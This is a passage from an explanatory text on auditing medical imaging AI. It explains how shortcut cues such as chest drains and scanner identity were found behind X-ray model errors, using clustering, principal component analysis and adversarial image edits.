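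A drain is a sign of hospital care, like the process variables at Mount Sinai, but it is visible on the X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the Mount Sinai model's 1,480 false alarms would mostly have seen hips without a fracture and might have found nothing in common between them. With the patients' records as well, the radiologist could have noticed that these patients resembled the fracture patients in age, falls and route through the hospital.

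Software can also search for groups that a person would overlook. In the chest X-ray study, a program sorted the collapsed-lung images into clusters by their features, without information about drains. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest errors. The same method found no useful groups in the arm and shoulder X-rays, so it is not dependable. It might have worked at Mount Sinai, where the image features clustered by scanner.

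Liu and colleagues recommend a similar check on the images themselves. They applied principal component analysis to brain scans from four sources, and the scans grouped by source until the researchers standardised them. At Mount Sinai, this check would have shown that the scanner could be identified from the images, but not that the fracture model depended on it.

Adversarial testing could have provided more direct evidence. An auditor could edit an X-ray from one scanner to look as if it came from another, leave the bone unchanged, and check whether the fracture score changed. This is easy to do for side markers and written text, which the auditor can cover or replace, but much harder for the scanner, because nobody has identified which features of the Mount Sinai images reveal the machine.
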